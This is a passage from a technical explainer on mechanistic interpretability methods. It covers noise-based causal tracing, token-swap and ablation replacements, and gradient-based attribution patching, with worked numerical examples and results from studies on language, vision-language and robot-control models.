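The researcher can reduce the scatter with little extra computation by also running the model with −z for each draw z and averaging the two results. The first-order terms cancel exactly within each pair, and the remaining scatter shrinks as σ², just like the mean. In the example, 50 pairs are enough at any noise level. This makes weak noise practical, but the result only measures the curvature of the metric around the clean embeddings and may poorly predict what happens when the noise destroys the subject.

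### A vanishing total effect does not mean a vanishing share

The indirect effect of a state also shrinks with σ², but the share of the damage that the state repairs need not. Let H′ be the Hessian of the metric when the researcher holds the state at its clean value and the noise acts only through the rest of the network. Then

average indirect effect ≈ ½σ² [tr(H′) − tr(H)]

average total effect ≈ −½σ² tr(H)

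Dividing the first by the second gives the normalised indirect effect:

1 − tr(H′)/tr(H)

The noise level cancels out of the share. The share is 1 if all the subject's influence passes through the restored state, because noise elsewhere then has no effect and H′ is zero. It is 0 if the state is irrelevant, because H′ then equals H. A researcher can therefore use weak noise to measure how much a state matters relative to the total, given enough draws to estimate two very small numbers.

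Each effect should be averaged over the noise draws before the ratio is computed. For a single draw of weak noise, both effects consist mostly of their first-order terms, and the total effect can easily be close to zero by chance. The ratio for that draw is then very large, and averaging many such ratios doesn't produce a stable result.

### Four noise levels in a mixture-of-experts model

A later experiment fits this picture fairly well. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, each layer has 128 experts and the router selects eight.

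Their metric was the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" against "Milan" for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". After adding noise to the subject, they restored the clean output of one layer at the last token. Layer 44 gave the best result, recovering 0.901 of the logit difference. They then restored only the contribution of a single expert in that layer, number 69, by adding the difference between its clean and noisy contributions. This recovered 0.463, about half as much.

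Lu and colleagues tested whether the noise level mattered by repeating the measurement on 128 prompts at four noise levels, keeping the layer and the expert fixed. The last column is the recovery divided by the drop.

| Noise, in embedding standard deviations | Average drop in logit difference | Average recovery from expert 69 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
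| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

Doubling the noise from one standard deviation to two multiplied the drop by 3.9, close to the factor of four that the small-noise formula predicts. Increasing the noise from two to three multiplied the drop by only 1.16, compared with a predicted 2.25, apparently because the drop was already near its maximum. The drop clearly levels off at high noise, but two points are too few to establish that it grows quadratically at low noise.

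The expert repairs about 8% of the damage at both one and three standard deviations of noise. Judged by raw recovery alone, it would seem to matter nearly five times as much at three standard deviations as at one. The estimate at one standard deviation is less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.040 to 0.165, or about 64% of the estimate on either side, compared with 27% at three standard deviations.

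The agreement with the formula has limits. Lu and colleagues used only one noise draw per prompt and kept only prompts where the noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5. This selection favours draws that happened to be harmful, so the first-order terms may not have cancelled completely. They also did not reselect the layer and expert at each noise level, so the check can't show whether weaker noise would have led them to a different expert. The 8% does not necessarily apply to other models either. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected by the same procedure recovered less than the other experts active in its layer.

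### Comparing models that the noise damages differently

The total effect also matters when researchers compare two models or two kinds of input. Park and Jo traced facts in two masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions and can use the words on both sides, and compared them with ordinary language models of similar size. Noise of three standard deviations produced very different gaps between the clean and corrupted probabilities in different models, so Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the gap for that fact before averaging.

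Park and Jo found the same early site in all four models, at the last token of the subject, but it was weaker in the diffusion models. This difference could have come from confidence, since restoration worked best on facts that a model predicted with high probability, so they compared facts with similar clean probabilities. For probabilities between 0.9 and 1, restoring the best state recovered 86% of the gap in LLaMA-3-8B but 49% in LLaDA-8B, its diffusion counterpart. For probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, it recovered 78% and 14%. They conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

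Park and Jo left out facts with clean probabilities below 0.1 because dividing by a small gap makes the ratio unstable, which is also the problem with averaging ratios from weak draws. Normalising also does not make the corruptions equivalent. The noise level cancels from the ratio only when the noise is weak, and at three standard deviations the damage could be nearly complete in one model but not in another. The difference Park and Jo found is large and appears in every band of clean probability, so I don't expect this to explain all of it, but repeating the comparison at several noise levels would be a useful check.

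Indirect effects are harder to compare when they are not divided by the total effect. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech in Multimodal Language Models?*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced facts in SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech. For speech, they located the part of the recording containing the subject and added noise to the corresponding tokens. The average indirect effects were much lower than for text, which they take as a sign that the recall mechanism carries over only partly. But their main comparison uses the logarithm of the indirect effect and does not divide by the total effect. If the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by less for speech than for text, the indirect effects would be smaller even if the same states carried the same share of the information.

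The choice of metric can also affect the results. Fierro and colleagues found that probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens relative to others. In the multilingual model EuroLLM, for instance, measuring probabilities made attention at the last subject token look more important than the MLPs at the last token of the prompt. They therefore based their main conclusions on logits. Using logits and ten draws of noise at three standard deviations, they found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM.

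### Is causal tracing more informative than gradients?

Meng and colleagues also claimed that causal tracing is more informative than gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. They computed integrated gradients for individual states, with 50 steps per path, and plotted them as heatmaps. The heatmaps were scattered and showed neither the early site nor the role of the MLPs in the middle layers.

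This did not fairly test whether gradients can estimate the effect of a patch. That estimate is the sum of the shares that integrated gradients assign to a vector's entries, but Meng and colleagues plotted the norm, or length, of the integrated gradient. Suppose state A has two entries with shares of +5 and −5, and state B has two entries with shares of +1 and +2. Patching A leaves the metric unchanged, while patching B raises it by 3. But the norms are 7.1 for A and 2.2 for B, so a heatmap of norms would make A look about three times as important as B.

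The integration path also matters. Here it would have to start from the state's value in the corrupted run, but Meng and colleagues do not name their baseline. Their heatmaps show that the norm of an integrated gradient is a bad substitute for causal tracing, which is a much narrower claim than the paper's.

Park and Jo's results are also evidence against the broader claim. In their two diffusion models, they multiplied each entry of an MLP's output by its gradient, added up the products and averaged the absolute value of the sum over facts. They then ranked windows of ten layers at the last subject token by this score. The rank correlation with causal tracing was 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

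This comparison covers layers at one position, and both methods produce smooth curves after averaging over ten layers, so high correlations are easier to get than for individual neurons or heads. Multiplying an activation by its gradient also estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero, whereas causal tracing restores its clean value in a run with noised inputs. Even so, one gradient per prompt was enough to find the same layers. Settling the original claim would require returning to GPT-2 XL, taking the dot product of each integrated gradient with the difference between the clean and corrupted states, and comparing the result with the indirect effects on the same draws of noise.

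## Choosing the replacement: noise or another prompt

Two changes of the same length can leave a network in very different states. Suppose a network encodes a landmark as two numbers, (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Colosseum. The logit for "Paris" is ten times the first number, and the logit for "Rome" is ten times the second. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logit difference (Paris minus Rome) is 10. Replacing (1, 0) with the Colosseum's (0, 1) is a change of length 1.41 and lowers the logit difference to −10. A change of the same length to (0, −1) leaves the logit difference at 10, and one to (2, −1) raises it to 30. Neither landmark produces these last two states, so the later layers may never have received anything like them in training.

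GPT-2 XL behaves similarly. Noise of one standard deviation moves each subject embedding by about 1.8, and it had very little average effect on the answer in Meng and colleagues' experiments. The embeddings of two unrelated tokens are typically not much further apart, at about 2.5 (√2 × 1.8), but replacing one landmark's name with another's usually changes the answer.

### Five replacement values

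*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines four replacement values: zero, the mean, noise and a value resampled from another input. The table also includes the token swap, which changes a few words to make another valid prompt.

| Replacement | What the researcher inserts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if this component adds nothing? |
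| Mean | The component's average over a set of inputs | How much does the output depend on the way this component varies between those inputs? |
| Resampled value | Its value on a randomly chosen input, averaging the effects over many draws | What happens if this component carries information about an unrelated input? |
| Noise | Its value after random numbers have blurred the embeddings | Which components can break or restore the answer when the key words are unreadable? |
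| Token swap | Its value on a matched prompt with a different answer | Which components carry the difference between these two prompts? |

Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many activations. If the saturated attention head from earlier, whose metric is 10p, has a score of 6 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half, the mean score is 2, which no input produces. Mean ablation then gives a metric of 8.8. Resampling gives 9.98 half of the time and 1.19 the other half, an average of 5.6. The results differ because the response curve is nonlinear.

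McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled of their four options, because every inserted value occurs naturally. But it is also noisy, and the effects of individual patches varied substantially when they used 15 alternative prompts per measurement in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

A value that occurs naturally on one input may still conflict with the rest of the network's state on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what other components have computed. Zero, the mean and a resampled value all delete everything the component computed about the input, so any difference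 between their effects must come from spoofing.

To estimate how much damage spoofing does, they used gradient descent to find, for each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the constant replacement that disturbs the network's predictions least. They used indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. The table gives the damage from each kind of replacement at the median component, relative to this best constant, and how closely each ranking of components matched the ranking from token swaps.

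| Replacement | Damage relative to the best constant | Rank correlation with token swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Token swap | 1.1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The best constant by definition does the least damage of any input-independent replacement, but the sizes of the gaps are an empirical result. Setting a typical component to zero does nine times as much damage as using the constant, although both erase the same information. Resampling does more damage than using the mean, presumably because it inserts a specific wrong name, while the mean is vaguer. Training doesn't keep the constant close to values that the network normally produces, so a low damage score does not prove that the constant leaves the network in an ordinary state.

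### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token swaps. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). In the swap experiments, they used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49%.

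They corrupted the subject, either by adding noise at the level Meng and colleagues had used or by swapping in the other subject. They then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Under noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, the early site Meng and colleagues had found. Under swaps, the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than under swaps, and the gap appeared whether the effect was measured by probability or by logit difference.

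When the effect is measured in probability, the softmax alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose Paris and Rome are the only possible answers and the clean logit difference is 6. A swap takes it to −6, while noise takes it to 0 by removing the evidence for both cities. Suppose restoring some MLPs then recovers a third of the lost logit difference in each case. Under the swap, the logit difference rises from −6 to −2 and the probability of Paris rises by 12 percentage points. Under noise, the logit difference rises from 0 to 2 and the probability rises by 38 points, over three times as much. But the normalised logit difference would be one third in both cases. Since Zhang and Nanda also found the gap with that metric, the softmax can't fully explain it.

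The two corruptions also differ in size, because the noise moves each embedding roughly twice the typical distance between two tokens. The experiment therefore changes the length of the patch, its direction and the validity of the prompt at once, so it can't show which change flattened the peak.

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. On their test prompts, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore localised the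 effect of attention at the last token less sharply than the constant did, although it localised the effect of MLPs at the subject more sharply than swaps did.

The height of the 42.6% peak is partly due to Li and Janson training the constant to make restoration as successful as possible. The near-zero recovery in the middle layers is more convincing because it occurred despite the same training.

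### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

Zhang and Nanda's other main experiment used 500 prompts from the John and Mary task. For the swap, they replaced the second "John", in "John gave a book to", with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. For the noised run, they added noise to that "John"'s embedding. They then restored the output of one attention head at a time and used the same cut-off of two standard deviations to detect heads. Heads are numbered by layer and position in it, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

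| Metric | Corruption | Heads with a positive effect | Heads with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
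| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by more laborious methods. The two corruptions detect different heads for every metric, as Zhang and Nanda emphasise, but how much they differ depends heavily on the metric. With logit difference, which they recommend, the lists differ only by head 3.0. With probability, noise misses two heads that the swap detects and detects three others.

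The result for head 0.10 is the most suspicious. On clean prompts, the head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name has occurred twice, which helps the network answer "Mary". It should therefore have a positive effect, but under noise its effect was negative, though less strongly so when measured by logit difference. This did not happen with swaps. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. They suggest that noise disrupts the early layers most, and head 0.10 reads the noised embedding directly.

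This explanation is incomplete, because the patched run replaces the head's disrupted output with its clean one. A negative effect means that either the disrupted output helped the right answer by accident, or the clean output does harm when the rest of the network is still processing noise. We can't determine which from the attention patterns alone.

### Does noise put the network off distribution?

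Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces off-distribution activations, internal states unlike those the network reaches on ordinary text. Their evidence comes from the name movers, three heads that work at the last token and copy whichever name they attend to.

| Run | Attention of the name movers |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 on "Mary", the correct name |
| Swapped | The same pattern with the names' roles exchanged, so "John" gets the larger share |
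| Noised | 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John" |

Zhang and Nanda take the nearly even split under noise as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism as well as removing information. But an undamaged network might also split evenly if it lacked information about who was giving the book. In "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", both names are reasonable answers, and nothing in the prompt favors either one.

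A further experiment gives stronger evidence. Which name the name movers attend to depends largely on signals from another group, the S-inhibition heads, which steer their attention away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of these heads in both corrupted runs. In the swapped run, this nearly restored the name movers' attention and brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery. In the noised run, the attention stayed disturbed and the logit difference reached only 0.49. If noise had only hidden the second name from the S-inhibition heads, restoring their outputs should have worked in both runs. Zhang and Nanda speculate that corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes.

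They call this evidence "tentative". A control run with the Alice prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda list among the possible corruptions for this task, would make it much more informative, because that prompt removes the repetition without adding noise. If restoring the S-inhibition heads worked in the Alice run, the failure in the noised run would be due to the noise. If it failed there too, the missing repetition would be the more likely cause.

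### Tasks where the comparison comes out differently

Zhang and Nanda also say they do not claim that the results under noise are illusory or inflated, and their arithmetic experiments support this caution. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two solved arithmetic problems and a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping in other random numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. The sharpness of a peak is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether a corruption is good or bad.

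Noise did worse on a task about years. GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. The swap changed 45 to 01. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads detected by the two methods as mostly disjoint, with only 7.10 and 9.1 in common, but their table shows more overlap. Swaps detected five helpful heads across the three metrics, and noise detected four of them (6.9, 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) with at least one metric. Noise also detected six other heads as helpful, which is a bigger problem than the one it missed because these detections would have misled anyone who took them at face value. One of the six, head 6.1, had a positive effect by probability and a negative effect by logit difference.

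The choice of words to corrupt can matter more than the choice between noise and swaps. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", both methods missed two of the three name movers. They then corrupted the first two names instead, either with noise or by replacing them with random names. When measured by logit difference, both methods detected the same five heads: all three name movers, plus 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer. Neither detected any S-inhibition heads.

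### What a token swap costs

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps where possible, and noise when the tokens don't align or no comparable word exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer swaps, and wrote in 2024 that few people had used noise recently. But Park and Jo used noise in 2026 for their diffusion models, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added it to every visual token of models that answer questions about images. Noise of three standard deviations reduced these models' accuracy to chance.

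The main advantage of noise is that it works on any prompt, whereas swaps need matched pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied four ways of corrupting text but could run patching on only two, replaced words and misspellings, because the others changed the number of tokens. Even for those two, it had to exclude examples where the lengths differed. Zhang and Nanda had 145 pairs, far fewer than the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues traced with noise. Li and Janson add that designing a pair is subjective and may be impossible for more general behaviours. Benchmarks avoid some of the subjectivity by fixing the pairs in advance, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes for a benchmark of methods that locate circuits. *MIB* (2025), which introduced that benchmark, also tries replacing the paired values with Li and Janson's learned constants.

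A swap also reveals only what differs between its two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect a political leader or help produce a country name.

Even a well-matched swap can have effects unrelated to its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models may react to any change in a prompt. It proposes comparing a targeted change, such as swapping a person's gender, with rewordings that should not affect the answer. If both change the output equally, the researcher can't attribute the effect to gender. The same baseline would be useful in patching experiments, where a paraphrase could show how large an effect to expect from an irrelevant change.

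Swaps also introduce a competing answer, which makes restoration harder. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model an image of random noise and inserted, at every layer, the text representations from a run with the real image. Accuracy was at least 81.9% on every task. When the receiving run contained a different real image, the inserted text representations did not override it. The noise experiment shows that the text positions carry enough information to produce the answer, and the swap shows that this information does not prevail when the image supports a different answer. A researcher who ran only one of the experiments could easily overestimate or underestimate the importance of the text positions.

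Researchers can also build swaps for images. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces Gaussian noise with pairs of images that differ in meaning. Where no good pair exists, researchers can at least use two unrelated corruptions to test whether a conclusion depends on one of them. *Where To Look?* (2026) did this with blur and a diffusion-based corruption when measuring how well causal importance correlated with spatial alignment in several vision-language models. For DeepSeek-VL, the correlation was about 0.05 under both corruptions. For LLaVA-NeXT, it was 0.042 under the diffusion-based corruption and −0.022 under blur. The correlation is therefore weak under either corruption, but its sign for LLaVA-NeXT depends on which one is used.

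## Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component of a large network separately can take millions of runs. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. It calculates the first-order effect of each patch and uses it to predict the finite effect of replacing the whole activation, although the gradient describes only an infinitesimal change.

### The algorithm

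In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presented the method as a fast substitute for patching each component in turn. To estimate the effects of restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, a researcher follows four steps.

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store those activations too, and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric in the corrupted run. This applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation.
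4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply each entry of the difference by the matching entry of the gradient, and add up the products.

For example, suppose a head's output is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The patch direction is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. To estimate the effect of inserting corrupted activations into the clean run instead, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the subtraction.

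The last step needs only arithmetic on stored numbers, so the total compute hardly depends on the number of components. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, and Nanda estimates a speedup of 30,000 times. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads position by position.

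Estimating patches from gradients saves even more computation for single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each activation would take its own forward pass, and the researcher would have to repeat the sweep for every pair of prompts.

### Where the estimates were good in GPT-2 small

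Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the John and Mary task. They matched well for the outputs of attention heads, whole attention layers, and MLP layers after the first. They also matched well for a head's queries and keys (the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores), its values (which carry the information the head moves), and its attention weights. The estimates were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, although a plot of the residual stream estimates still roughly showed where the information travelled.

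Nanda mainly attributes the poor gradient estimates for residual stream patches to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Whether a patch is small therefore depends on the size of the rest of the stream. A single head contributes a small part of the stream, while a residual stream patch replaces the whole stream at a given position.

Normalisation can make a gradient estimate of a patch's effect wrong. Suppose a stream of two numbers is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Colosseum, the network rescales it to length 1, and the logit difference is then ten times the first number minus ten times the second. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes the logit difference from 10 to −10, a finite effect of −20. At (1, 0), a small change to the first number only changes the stream's length, which the rescaling undoes, so the gradient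 with respect to that number is zero. The first-order effect of the patch direction (−1, 1) is therefore −10, half the true value, because it includes the effect of adding the Colosseum but not of removing the Eiffel Tower.

This surprised Nanda, who had expected patches near the last layer to work almost perfectly because so little computation remains. He suggests treating the normalisation's scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass, which gives exactly −20 in this example. Kramár and colleagues analysed this remedy in a toy network that only normalises. It improves the estimate when the old and new vectors have similar lengths but point in very different directions, and often worsens it when the vectors are close together. If a patch doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change, while the version with the constant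 factor predicts that the logit difference will double. They did not test the remedy in real models.

The gradient estimate probably fails at the first MLP layer for another reason. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and later layers use its output to identify the token. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so training doesn't require the network to respond smoothly to states halfway between two of them.

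Nanda also expected saturation to cause two kinds of error. If a patch moves an activation out of a flat region, the gradient is near zero and the researcher misses an important component (a false negative). If it moves an activation into a flat region, the estimate is too large (a false positive). False positives are less harmful because the researcher will probably patch the highest-scoring components anyway and discover the mistake, but is unlikely to check a component that appears to do nothing.

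An inaccurate gradient estimate was arguably useful in GPT-2 small, where it could reveal a redundant head that a real patch would not have revealed. The model has backup heads, which adjust their attention when a name mover head fails. Nanda found that these adjustments could largely cancel over the full patch but be strongly nonlinear along the way, so the slope at the start could be large.

### Finding circuits from edges

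An early application was automatic circuit discovery. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the edges of the network instead of its components. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. Their method, edge attribution patching, computes the absolute value of the first-order effect of corrupting each edge, averages it over pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest scores.

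They compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges by running real patches. They measured how well each method recovered circuits that earlier researchers had mapped for three tasks: completing a sentence about John and Mary, predicting the year a war ended, and completing a Python function's documentation. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC did best on the third when it used KL divergence as its metric.

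However, the gradient estimates were inaccurate. On the Python task, the estimated and true effects of the edges had an R² of only 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.53. Syed and colleagues take the slope to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, but it comes from scatter rather than a general tendency to overestimate. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviations must be almost equal.

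The gradient method did clearly overestimate the effects of some individual edges. Syed and colleagues gradually moved several of these outliers from their clean to their corrupted values and found that the response curves were steepest at the start. These edges all came from the embeddings, and Syed and colleagues suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the later layers.

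An inaccurate estimate can still recover a circuit, because the circuit's edges only need to score higher than most of the others. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits used as the correct answers are themselves imperfect, so a good match with them is weaker evidence than a good match with the effects of real patches.

The method fails when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output. In the clean run this divergence is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is zero for every edge, and all the first-order effects are zero however large the finite effects are. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as logit difference. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that did better than gradients alone on the Python task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version by Hanna and colleagues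 that adds integrated gradients.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues studied the false negatives more closely in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the gradient from the clean run to predict the effects of inserting activations from another prompt. In one pair, the clean prompt named Barcelona as the city and asked for the country, and the other prompt did the same with Beijing. In the largest model, the estimates ranked many queries and keys with large true effects far too low.

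The cause is the saturation described earlier. On the clean prompt, an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that almost no gradient reaches the query and the key. The estimated effect of replacing the query is therefore close to zero, even if the replacement would change the weight a lot.

Their remedy is to calculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only after it. The researcher combines the replacement query with the existing keys, computes the new attention weights, subtracts the old ones, and multiplies the difference by the gradient with respect to the attention weights. In the earlier example of a saturated head, this gives the finite effect of −8.78 exactly, because the metric was ten times the attention weight. In a real network, the estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to how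 the later part of the network responds.

Correcting keys takes more work than correcting queries because changing one query affects the attention weights at one position, while changing one key affects every position that can attend to it. Repeating the softmax for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in time proportional to the square, like ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

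They treat neurons similarly, measuring each one after its activation function instead of before. Suppose the function is ReLU and a patch raises the neuron's input from −1 to 2, so its output rises from 0 to 2. Overwriting the input has exactly the same effect on the network as overwriting the output. But the gradient at an input of −1 is zero, so the first-order effect computed from the input is zero, while an estimate computed from the output includes the full rise of 2. The same intervention can therefore have two different first-order effects, depending on where the researcher takes the gradient.

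These false negatives do not necessarily contradict Nanda's good results for queries and keys, because he used a different model and different prompts, and he took the gradient in the corrupted run. A saturated weight hides an effect only if it is saturated in the run where the gradient is computed.

### Effects that cancel

The other failure can occur even when the gradient is fairly accurate along every path. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

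Kramár and colleagues prevent the paths from cancelling with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because the estimate is always zero when the neuron's own layer is blocked.

Suppose the network in this example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 5. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.05. The score is (5 + 8 × 0.05) / 9 = 0.6, compared with 0.05 before. This score no longer estimates the patch's effect, and it is close to the true total of 0.5 only by coincidence, but it ranks the neuron high enough for a researcher to test it. A neuron whose only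 effect is a direct effect of 0.05 would still score 0.05.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

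### How much the remedies help

AtP\* combines both remedies. Kramár and colleagues evaluated it by how many forward passes it takes to find the components with the largest true effects. The count covers both computing the estimates and verifying them by patching components one at a time, in order of estimated effect. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching components in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* generally missed fewer important components. They show the improvement mainly in plots of ranks and pass counts, so no single number summarizes it.

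For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recalculating the softmax. GradDrop found some important neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but it needs an extra backward pass for every layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves that number. Because of these extra passes, AtP\* scored worse than the softmax correction alone on the paper's summary measure of compute. GradDrop also helped less when results were averaged over many pairs of prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

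Their recommendations follow from this.

| What the researcher is studying | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| One pair of prompts | AtP\* |
| Attention components over many pairs | Attribution patching with the softmax recalculated |
| Neurons over many pairs | Ordinary attribution patching |
| Whole layers | Probably real patches |

Whole layers are few enough to patch directly, and a larger change is more likely to have a nonlinear effect.

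The method was only somewhat less effective when the prompts were two unrelated snippets of text instead of a carefully matched pair. But on the John and Mary task, AtP\* was notably worse at predicting the effects of restoring clean activations than of inserting corrupted ones, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation. This matters because causal tracing and Nanda's version of attribution patching both restore clean activations.

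They also tested whether the estimates ranked components correctly, not whether the estimated sizes were correct. Their results are therefore good evidence for using AtP\* to choose which components to patch, but not for reporting its scores as effects.

Verification removes false positives but can't find components that the ranking has placed too low. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the unverified components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effects that the ranking could have missed. This method relies on the effects of the components in a subset approximately adding up.

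### A robot model where the estimates failed

These experiments all used language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each receives camera images and a written instruction, and a module called the action expert generates the movements. The metric was the model's prediction error on recorded demonstrations of the task.

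They corrupted the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym, such as "mug" with "cup"
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene, such as a trombone
- deleting the whole instruction

They computed gradient estimates for the attention output of each layer in the action expert, using 10,000 moments from the demonstrations, and then ran real patches on some of the layers. The table compares the estimated effects with the measured ones. Pearson's r measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ compares only their order.

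| Model | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.490) | 0.097 (p = 0.448) |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 (p = 0.486) | 0.251 (p = 0.067) |

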